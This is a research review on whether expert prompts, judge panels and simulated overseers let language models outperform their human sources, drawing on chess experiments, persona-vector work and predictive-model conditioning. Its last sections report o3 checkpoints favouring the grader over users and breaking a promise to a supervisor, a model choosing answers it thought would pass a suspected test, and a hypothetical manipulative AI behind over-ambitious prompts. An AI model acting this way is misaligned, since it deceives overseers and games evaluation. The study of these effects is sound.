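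Consulting more experts, whether people or models, helps only if they make different mistakes. Ten dietitians who learned the same outdated guideline will outvote a colleague who knows the new one. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten panels of three from their five best model judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The leading judges shared most of their errors, so voting removed hardly any.

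For some questions, it isn't clear that experts should be the standard. A psychologist knows better than a layperson whether a treatment works, but an ordinary reader is arguably the better judge of which response is easier for ordinary readers to follow. "Which response was better overall?" covers both the quality of the advice and how easy it is to read, so a model whose answers move toward the experts' may have become better at spotting bad advice, or may just have adopted their taste in writing.

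Research proposals can be tested by carrying them out. Liu and colleagues did not do this with the ideas they scored, so nobody knows whether the ones that the experts and GPT-6 Astra both rated highly would have worked. Testing even a few dozen could show which judge was right where the two disagreed, which would make it possible to recognize a judge that was better than the experts.

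## Models trained on sources of known skill

Chess ratings are calculated from game results, so measuring a player's skill doesn't require an expert's judgment. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the available game points against them. If a model learns only from players rated below 1000 and then plays at 1500, it is better than everyone it learned from.

### Learning from weak players

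In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three small models, each with 50 million weights, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned as language models do, by predicting the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers gave them no board, rules or player ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

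The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a 10% probability plays it one time in ten. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays its most probable move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

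### Why a low temperature works like a vote

If p(a) is the probability of a move a, the usual way to apply a temperature τ is

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible moves b. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Lower values increase the large probabilities at the expense of the small ones, and as τ approaches 0 the most probable move takes all the probability. Zhang and colleagues' proofs use a slightly different formula with the same limit. Since the model has learned how often players choose each move, its most probable move is the one that most players would choose. Always playing that move is like holding a vote among the players.

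Suppose 40 of 100 players choose the best move in a position. The other 60 might split evenly among six different mistakes or all make the same one. The table shows the percentage of the time that the model would find the best move in each case.

| Temperature | Six different mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 16 |
| Close to 0 | 100 | 0 |

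Sampling at temperature 1 is in effect picking one player's move at random, so the distribution of mistakes doesn't affect how often the model plays the best move. At low temperatures, sampling is closer to a vote among the players, which removes independent errors but amplifies shared ones. If 40 of 100 players choose the best move, it wins when the other 60 are split evenly among six mistakes, but loses when they all make the same one.

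For a model to beat the best player and not just the average one, the best player must also make mistakes that the others outvote. If the same 40 players found the best move in every position, voting would only make the model as good as those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't surpass its best source at temperature 1 if k sources contribute equally on every question. Its average score R is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best one:

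$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{source}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{source}_i)$$

In 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This uneven gain makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

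Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its sources were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but random slips aren't all that separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. If most 1500 players overlook the same idea, they will vote together for the wrong move. Players' choices in about 3,000 common positions did vary less in the data with the higher rating limits.

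This evidence is fairly thin. It comes from only three sets of games, and the measure of variety mostly covers openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once. Both successful models also stopped at about 1500, which might be the limit for a small model that can't see the board. Training the same model on much stronger players would help separate these explanations.

Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But nobody had measured the skill of the people who wrote those models' training text, so this result can't show that the models surpassed them.

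### Experts who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people in its training data. The first is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the sources who know that subject would. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge from different sources to answer a question that none of them could.

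The researchers tested all three in an invented world, with facts such as "The sibling of Nerythra is Glyndorath". Each simulated expert had its own version of these facts, some of them false, and wrote paragraphs based on it. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts. For the first two tests they used GPT-2, a model from 2019.

In the denoising test, every expert knew the same share of the facts and had a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The most probable answer was usually right because the experts made different mistakes. For a typical fact, about 20 experts believed the truth and the other 80 were spread over many wrong answers,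 so the true answer was the most common one.

Skill selection needs experts with different specialties who write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and varied how strictly the experts kept to their own topics. Even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their topics.

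In the mixture formula from the first section, every expert in the denoising test would have the same weight, p(s | x), on every question. In skill selection, an expert's weight is higher on the questions that expert answers well. For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can surpass both at temperature 1 only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here r is how well a source does on a question, g is the probability that the text on that question comes from that source, and the average is over all test questions.

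A hypothetical lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cooking 30% of the time, and a cook has the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of questions on both subjects, each would score 60%. If both write equally often about each subject, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 also scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cook writes 80% of the text about cooking, the model scores 78% without any voting, which is better than either of them.

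This experiment is the closest match to evoking the right expert for each question, but its prompts never named an expert. The subject of each question was enough of a cue, because most of the people who wrote about that subject understood it.

Abreu and colleagues present selection as the solution when non-experts share misconceptions, but their experiment doesn't really test this. The experts' false beliefs still seem to have been random, so voting could have produced some of the gain. Shared misconceptions would make selection much harder. Suppose one expert in 100 understands a topic and always writes about it, while the other 99 share a false belief. If each of the 99 writes about the topic 10% as often as the one who understands it, there will be about ten false statements for every true one. The truth would be the most common answer only if each of the 99 wrote about the topic less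 than about 1% as often.

Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know. On some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the people who write the most may be the least accurate. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as an astrologer would, because most people who write about astrology believe in it.

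Only skill generalization would take a model beyond what any single source knows. Abreu and colleagues tested it with questions that required one fact from each of two experts, such as who is married to the president of a country. A newer model with a billion weights got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%, and writing out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. More examples of combined facts in the training data also helped. Writing out the step reduces the problem to skill selection, because some expert knows each fact.

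### Asking for a stronger player

Chess also offers a test of something much like an expert label. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, each starting with both players' ratings. Before the first move, a rating is only a label, but an accurate one. They then tested several versions of Allie against people on Lichess.

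With the label set to the opponent's rating, Allie performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100 and at 2136 against players rated about 2500. Changing the label moved its play by about 1,000 points, a far larger effect than most expert labels have had on language models. An obvious difference is that every game in Allie's training data was labeled with a measured skill level.

When the label was set to 2500 and Allie always chose the most probable move, it still performed at only 2260 against the strongest group. Adding search, which means examining possible continuations before choosing a move, closed the gap. A version that searched longer in positions where people tend to think longer reached 2528. Strong players calculate ahead, so imitating their moves without the calculation reproduces only part of their skill, much as asking a language model for an immediate answer loses the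 benefit of written steps.

A low rating doesn't seem to remove a model's knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, another model that predicts human moves from the players' ratings. They chose positions where the model blundered at low ratings and found the best move at high ones. Probes of its activations for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating.

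The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which converts the activations into a move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. So Maia-2's activations contained most of the information needed to choose the better move even when it played as a beginner, just as the quirky language models still represented the truth when answering as Bob.

However, the retraining targets were the best moves in positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest rating. Jiao and colleagues also trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers mostly made play worse in positions that depended on other concepts. The researchers do not claim that language models work the same way.

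### Judges who make the same mistakes

A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes weaken a panel, by converting k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges are equivalent to ten independent judges if ρ is 0, and to one judge if ρ is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of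 the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared three leading models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate, and found that they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

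People may be more independent than this. On the same three sets of questions, Kohli's equivalent figures were 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But that study treated whatever answer most of 100 annotators chose as correct, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. The comparison therefore can't show how common such mistakes are. On *TruthfulQA* questions, most annotators could easily choose the myth.

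The SmartVault is an extreme case. If a fake diamond fools one ordinary observer, averaging the judgments of a thousand simulated ordinary observers would only make the wrong verdict more certain. Simulating a better judge requires a context that gives more weight to the few people who understand how someone could tamper with the camera.

Skill selection works on ordinary text because people choose what to write about, but paid graders usually judge whatever they receive. If all of them grade every subject equally often, the subject of a question doesn't indicate which grader is likely to be right. A model trained on the pooled grades can still remove independent errors, but it cannot favor the graders who understand the subject.

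Recording who gave each judgment might help. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning from many people's actions when the data show who took each action but not how skilled they are. The method estimates each person's skill in each situation while learning what a skilled person would do. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames, and can surpass the best person in the data.

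But the method assumes that less skilled people act more randomly. Graders who share a misconception are consistent, so if they are in the majority, the method could wrongly identify them as the experts. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic world has the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes. Such a set would provide some of the information about skill that ratings provide in chess, though only for the kinds of question that someone can check.

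## Why expert prompts add little, and what follows for simulated overseers

Adding "expert" to a prompt barely changes most exam scores, even though changing the rating at the top of a game changed Allie's playing strength by about 1,000 points. Plausible explanations are that the assistant model may already answer near its best, the label may be poor evidence that an accurate author is speaking, the model may lack the knowledge, or the label may mainly change style and how the model follows instructions. Which explanation is right matters for simulated overseers. A stronger cue could make up for a weak label, but no cue can supply missing knowledge, and a label that only changes style might make a simulated judge more persuasive without improving its judgments.

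*R²A* (2026), which presents a method for getting models to play personas, splits the effect of a persona prompt into two parts:

$$\pi(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q(z \mid x, p)\, P(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

Here x is the task, p is the persona prompt, z is the persona that the model adopts and τ is its response. Selection, q, is how likely the model is to adopt each persona, and realization, P, is how it then responds. This is the mixture formula with an integral in place of the sum. An expert label can fail at selection if the model was already simulating experts or if the label hardly shifts it toward them. It can fail at realization if the simulated expert knows no more than the default speaker or differs from it only in manner.

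The four explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Base models | Low-knowledge personas | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already near its best | Expert labels help more than they help assistants | Large losses | Less and less to gain |
| Label is poor evidence | Labels help a little, examples and reliable records help a lot | Large losses, since few accurate writers call themselves toddlers | Labels stay weak, good evidence works better |
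| Missing knowledge | No persona helps | Losses only on questions the model can answer | Accuracy rises with or without a label |
| Style and instructions | Tone changes, accuracy doesn't | Losses from refusals, odd formats and deliberate mistakes | The model plays the role more faithfully, for better or worse |

### The default speaker

There is good evidence that assistant models have a default persona. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They called these persona vectors. As Marks and colleagues describe the work, strengthening a vector produces its trait. They also say that prompts, examples and fine-tuning all shift a model along the same vectors. That supports treating prompting and fine-tuning as two forms of conditioning.

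Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked at when the vectors form. They had a model continue text about a character with a trait and text about a character with the opposite trait, averaged the activations over each set of continuations, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Adding v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant model, so later training had mostly strengthened or weakened personas that already existed. Evil and sycophancy fell mainly in the stage that trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers.

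A model trained on only 0.22% of its training text has learned very little, so a direction found at that point can't contain much knowledge. Strengthening it presumably changes the model's persona without changing its knowledge. However, the four traits in the experiment were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, and expertise might work differently.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps where the default persona lies among others. The researchers had three open assistant models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle.

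This would explain why personas lower accuracy more easily than they raise it, since a model's default behavior is already close to an analyst's and far from a fool's. The models also tended to take on professional roles without giving up their default identity. When a prompt told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. It claimed to come from São Paulo only after Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the assistant's end.

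The same direction exists in base models. When the researchers pushed a base model toward the assistant end of that direction and had it complete "My job is to", it more often described the work of a therapist or consultant. Developers therefore seem to have built the assistant largely from depictions of helpful professionals already in the training text.

However, Lu and colleagues did not measure accuracy role by role, so similarity to a consultant doesn't establish accuracy. Their angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the default doesn't determine how a persona behaves. In another test, they kept the models' activations within the assistant's normal range, which cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on tests of knowledge, math and other skills. Models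 evidently lose little accuracy by staying in the default persona, but they were probably already in that range for most exam questions.

The exam results fit the idea that assistants already answer near their best, and so does the programming experiment, in which two 2026 models had almost no room to improve. The judging results fit it badly. GPT-4 agreed with dietitians and psychologists much less often than a typical expert would have, and the expert label closed only a small part of the gap. GPT-3.5 was also far from its best on the last-letter puzzle until a prompt got it to write out the steps. At most, assistants are near the best they can do by adopting a different persona, and they may be able to do much better by working longer.

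### Weak cues, missing knowledge and style

An expert prompt might add little accuracy either because the assistant has little room to improve or because the expert label is weak evidence that an expert wrote the text. The earlier example, in which experts are right 90% of the time and laypeople 40%, can help distinguish these explanations. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a cue adds, depending on how much more likely the cue is in experts' text than in laypeople's and how much probability the model already gives to experts.

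| Cue | 20% experts at the start | 95% experts at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely in experts' text | +6.7 | +1.2 |
| 36 times as likely in experts' text | +35.0 | +2.4 |

Most experiments with expert labels fall in the top right cell, where little effect should be expected. Experiments with better cues or base models would be more informative. Better cues have worked where researchers tried them. Example statements beat named personas in Choi and Li's experiment, and Allie's ratings were reliable because they came from game results. But in both cases the models were learning to match a person's opinions or level of play, which is different from improving on a default that may already be good.

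In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give an example of how a model can treat a prompt as evidence about a document. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a reasonable guess at what a document with that title would say. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote the introduction to a report that presented a full solution.

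Naming a more specific source clearly changed the text, but it may only have made the claims in it stronger. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution. The same addition did not seem to work on the base model, which counts somewhat against the view that base models respond more to evidence about the author. They tried only a few prompts, so this evidence is anecdotal.

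Large studies of expert labels have not compared a base model's accuracy with that of the assistant built from it. In the closest comparison, by Occhipinti and colleagues, demographic profiles helped base models more often than assistants, but for reasons that had little to do with expertise.

Missing knowledge must explain some failures. Marks and colleagues mention assistants that say 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscount the letters in "strawberry", and they think such mistakes mostly reflect the limits of the underlying model. The same limits would explain why giving Vicuna expert personas made no consistent difference in subjects where it was close to guessing.

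But models often contain knowledge that their answers leave out. The quirky models' activations still held the right answer when they answered as Bob, and a model asked to write as a data scientist produced a warning about fluids and brain injury that its default answer had omitted. Researchers could test whether knowledge is missing in a particular case by taking the questions a model still gets wrong with an expert label and checking whether it gets them right after fine-tuning on other questions, or when given room to reason. If either works, the label failed for some reason other than missing knowledge.

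The evidence that labels change style is the most direct. Expert personas made open-ended answers longer, deeper and less clear, while model judges disagreed about whether the answers were more correct. Style also explains why some irrelevant personas lowered scores so much. For example, a scoring program could not read the poet persona's algebra answers. However, models with a role broke other rules in the request more often, so "better instruction following" is too generous a description. Adding a role seems to weaken the influence of the rest of the prompt.

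This explanation does not fit the strongest models well. If they follow a role more faithfully, they should be better at playing a child who gets things wrong, but GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% when playing a 10- or 11-year-old. These models may interpret "typical child" as an instruction to change only the voice, not the answer itself.

Expert prompts probably add little on exam questions because the speaker a model simulates by default is already fairly expert, and the expert label carries little evidence about the speaker. In open-ended work, style explains more of the prompts' effect. Judging is the least settled case because the default judge sometimes resembles a layperson, so a better cue could help.

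### Prompting for a truthful superhuman speaker

Some alignment researchers expect conditioning to do much more for future models. Suppose a model has worked out things that no human knows. A prompt could contain extremely hard questions, each followed by the correct answer. If the model can tell that the answers are correct, it should predict that the next answer will be correct too, even when no human could supply it.

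In its strongest form, the proposal only needs a prompt that makes a truthful superhuman speaker likely enough that working out what this speaker believes helps the model predict the text. Researchers could then look for that belief in the activations, even if the model doesn't state it. It is easier to get a model to represent whether a statement is true than to make sure it reports this truthfully.

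A method from 2022 shows how the search might work without any human labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that assigns probabilities to a statement and its negation, and requires them to be consistent:

$$p(\text{statement}) + p(\text{negation}) = 1$$

The method also favors confident probabilities, because otherwise it could satisfy the equation by answering 50% to everything. It was right about 71% of the time on a range of tasks, compared with 67% for asking the models directly.

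Many things besides truth satisfy this equation, including what a typical human believes. Proponents expect a model to represent only a few such "truth-like" features: what is true, what a human would say, and perhaps what a misaligned AI would say. Even if there were 1,024 candidates, ten yes-or-no facts would be enough to pick one out. Questions that no human can answer would provide one of these facts, because the feature for human opinion should be near 50% on them, while the feature for the model's belief should be near 0% or 100%.

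Critics reply that language models are good at role-play and may represent hundreds of viewpoints. A prompt for a superhuman speaker could produce a superhuman anarchist, a superhuman liberal and many others, each consistent and confident. They would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority could be wrong. The 2022 experiments couldn't rule this out because they tested the method on questions whose answers people already knew, and on such questions human opinion usually matches the truth.

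The best reply is that representing a viewpoint takes up computation, and an anarchist's opinion doesn't help a model process a text about chemistry. Lu and colleagues give this some support. They found that between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among the several hundred role vectors they computed, so personas may have much more in common than their names suggest. But these directions describe character, and people with the same character can hold different beliefs.

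The test on unanswerable questions separates a speaker who knows a lot from one who doesn't, but it can't distinguish a truthful speaker from a superhuman ideologue, who would be just as confident. Telling them apart would take other evidence, which is hardest to get on the questions where an overseer most needs help. In mathematics, computer-checked proofs can now supply correct answers that no human has worked out, but there is no comparable way to check whether a complicated plan is safe.

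### When a better answer suggests a different author

Hubinger and colleagues treat conditioning as a serious strategy. They compare a language model to the SmartVault's predictor, except that the language model's "camera" is the process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt is like a partial view from this camera. The model infers what kind of world would produce that view, then predicts the rest of it.

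In principle, a detailed prompt could produce a much better judge than a bare expert label would. It could describe a review by a large team of specialists, with months to work and every record available, and the model would predict their report. Hubinger and colleagues hope this approach can get models to do any task that a group of highly capable people, real or hypothetical, could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They consider it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of these models.

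The central weakness is that a prompt can specify only observable text, not the quality of the people who produced it. An excellent team might write "The reviewers found no tampering", but so might a careless or dishonest one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest attaching the true date and web address to documents during training, so that a prompt could name a particular source more reliably than by mentioning it in passing. This is like adding player ratings to chess games, except that a web address identifies a source without measuring how good it is.

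A prompt that asks for exceptionally good text may also lead the model to predict an AI whose aims nobody has checked, because the better the text described, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly the work of a computer by 2022. GPT-3.5 ended one essay about the future of AI with a line attributing the essay to an AI writer.

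Suppose the model gives a probability m to a world with a manipulative superhuman AI that would produce whatever the prompt describes. In a world without one, humans would produce it with probability h. Once the model has read the prompt, the probability that the AI is behind the text is

$$\frac{m}{m + (1-m)\,h}$$

Suppose m is 0.1%. If the prompt describes work that humans would produce with a probability of 1%, the AI's share is about 9%. If that probability is only 0.01%, the share is about 91%. A more ambitious prompt can therefore be more dangerous even though the prior probability of such an AI hasn't changed.

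Hubinger and colleagues discuss many ways to reduce the risk, such as describing a world in which a disaster has halted AI development but safety researchers keep working. Prompts like this are improbable, so they run into the same problem. The most practical advice is to ask for no more than the model can do, because asking for more adds risk with no benefit. They accept that conditioning on human authors is no longer safe once the task is beyond any conceivable group of humans.

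For a simulated overseer, this favors the modest goal of resembling the best specialists over surpassing everyone. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't remove the concern, because if a model is predicting a reasoner, each step is only as trustworthy as that reasoner.

The strongest objection is that current assistants may not be predictors in the required sense. Hubinger and colleagues allow that training on human feedback could either condition the original predictor or turn it into something else, and their safety arguments would no longer apply if it did the latter. Marks and colleagues think the persona account still held up well in 2025, even though developers greatly expanded this later training during the year, but they are less sure that the account will continue to hold.

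### Ability without a persona

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. No human had proved it, so the training data contained no human proof for the models to imitate.

Developers can build abilities like this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever scores well. In mathematics, an automatic check can provide the score, so nobody has to tell the model to answer as a great mathematician or show it how one would solve the problem. Marks and colleagues note that programs starting from random weights have become superhuman at chess and Go this way without seeing any human games. The evidence for language models is more mixed. Small ones seem to have gained new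 abilities from training on difficult chess puzzles, but models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes.

Adding "You are a world-class mathematician" to the prompt might well make no difference to a model that already proves new theorems, because the model may use a mathematician's ability by default. The label might also make no difference if the problem takes hours of work and the experiment allows only a short answer. A null result shows only that the label added little to that model under those conditions, and the model's ability could still be very high or very low.

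The theorems are also weak evidence that a model trained on ordinary human judgments would answer as a better judge would. A proof checker rejects a bad proof even if every mathematician likes it, but human graders can't catch mistakes they all share. Even a model that can work out both the truth and what the graders will say scores higher in training by predicting the graders.

### Siding with the grader

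*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether a model does what users and developers want or what the grader, the automated process that scores its output, will reward. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the right behavior. The paper studies four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

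The researchers therefore made them conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on the preferences, so the copies couldn't simply imitate one. The measure was how much the use of a style changed between the two copies:

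$$\Delta = \log\frac{r_1}{1 - r_1} - \log\frac{r_2}{1 - r_2}$$

Here r₁ is the share of programs that use the style when the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative, and r₂ is the share when their preferences are reversed. Each term is the log of the odds, which keeps changes near 0% and 100% from looking too small. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

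On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

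Coding style has no right answer, but Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then needed the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if the preferences were reversed. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Reversing the preferences thus changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 later.

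Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests showed a similar pattern. Learning to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, both open models.

If the late checkpoint's behavior is typical, a model trained on ordinary people's judgments would tend to give the answers those people reward. Prompting it to answer as a wiser judge would have to compete with what it had learned about its actual grader. This is a practical form of the human simulator problem, but it can arise even when the model has the better answer and understands what its developers want. In one example, the late checkpoint broke its promise even after recalling that OpenAI's leadership treated broken commitments as failures.

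The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one training run and short coding tasks, and the safety training that o3's checkpoints lacked might have changed the result. The grader was a program that scored code, and no one tested whether a model would repeat a human grader's factual mistake while representing the truth. The method could be adapted to test this by teaching one copy of a model that its grader accepts a popular myth while users want the facts, and teaching another copy the reverse. If later checkpoints increasingly repeated the myth to please the grader, that result would be much closer to the case that matters for oversight.

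Such a test would probably have to change the model's beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model may think the statement is a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 did think this and chose the users' style, apparently because it thought that would pass the test. Prompting a model to simulate a better judge could go wrong in the same way if the model gives the answer it expects an evaluator to approve of.
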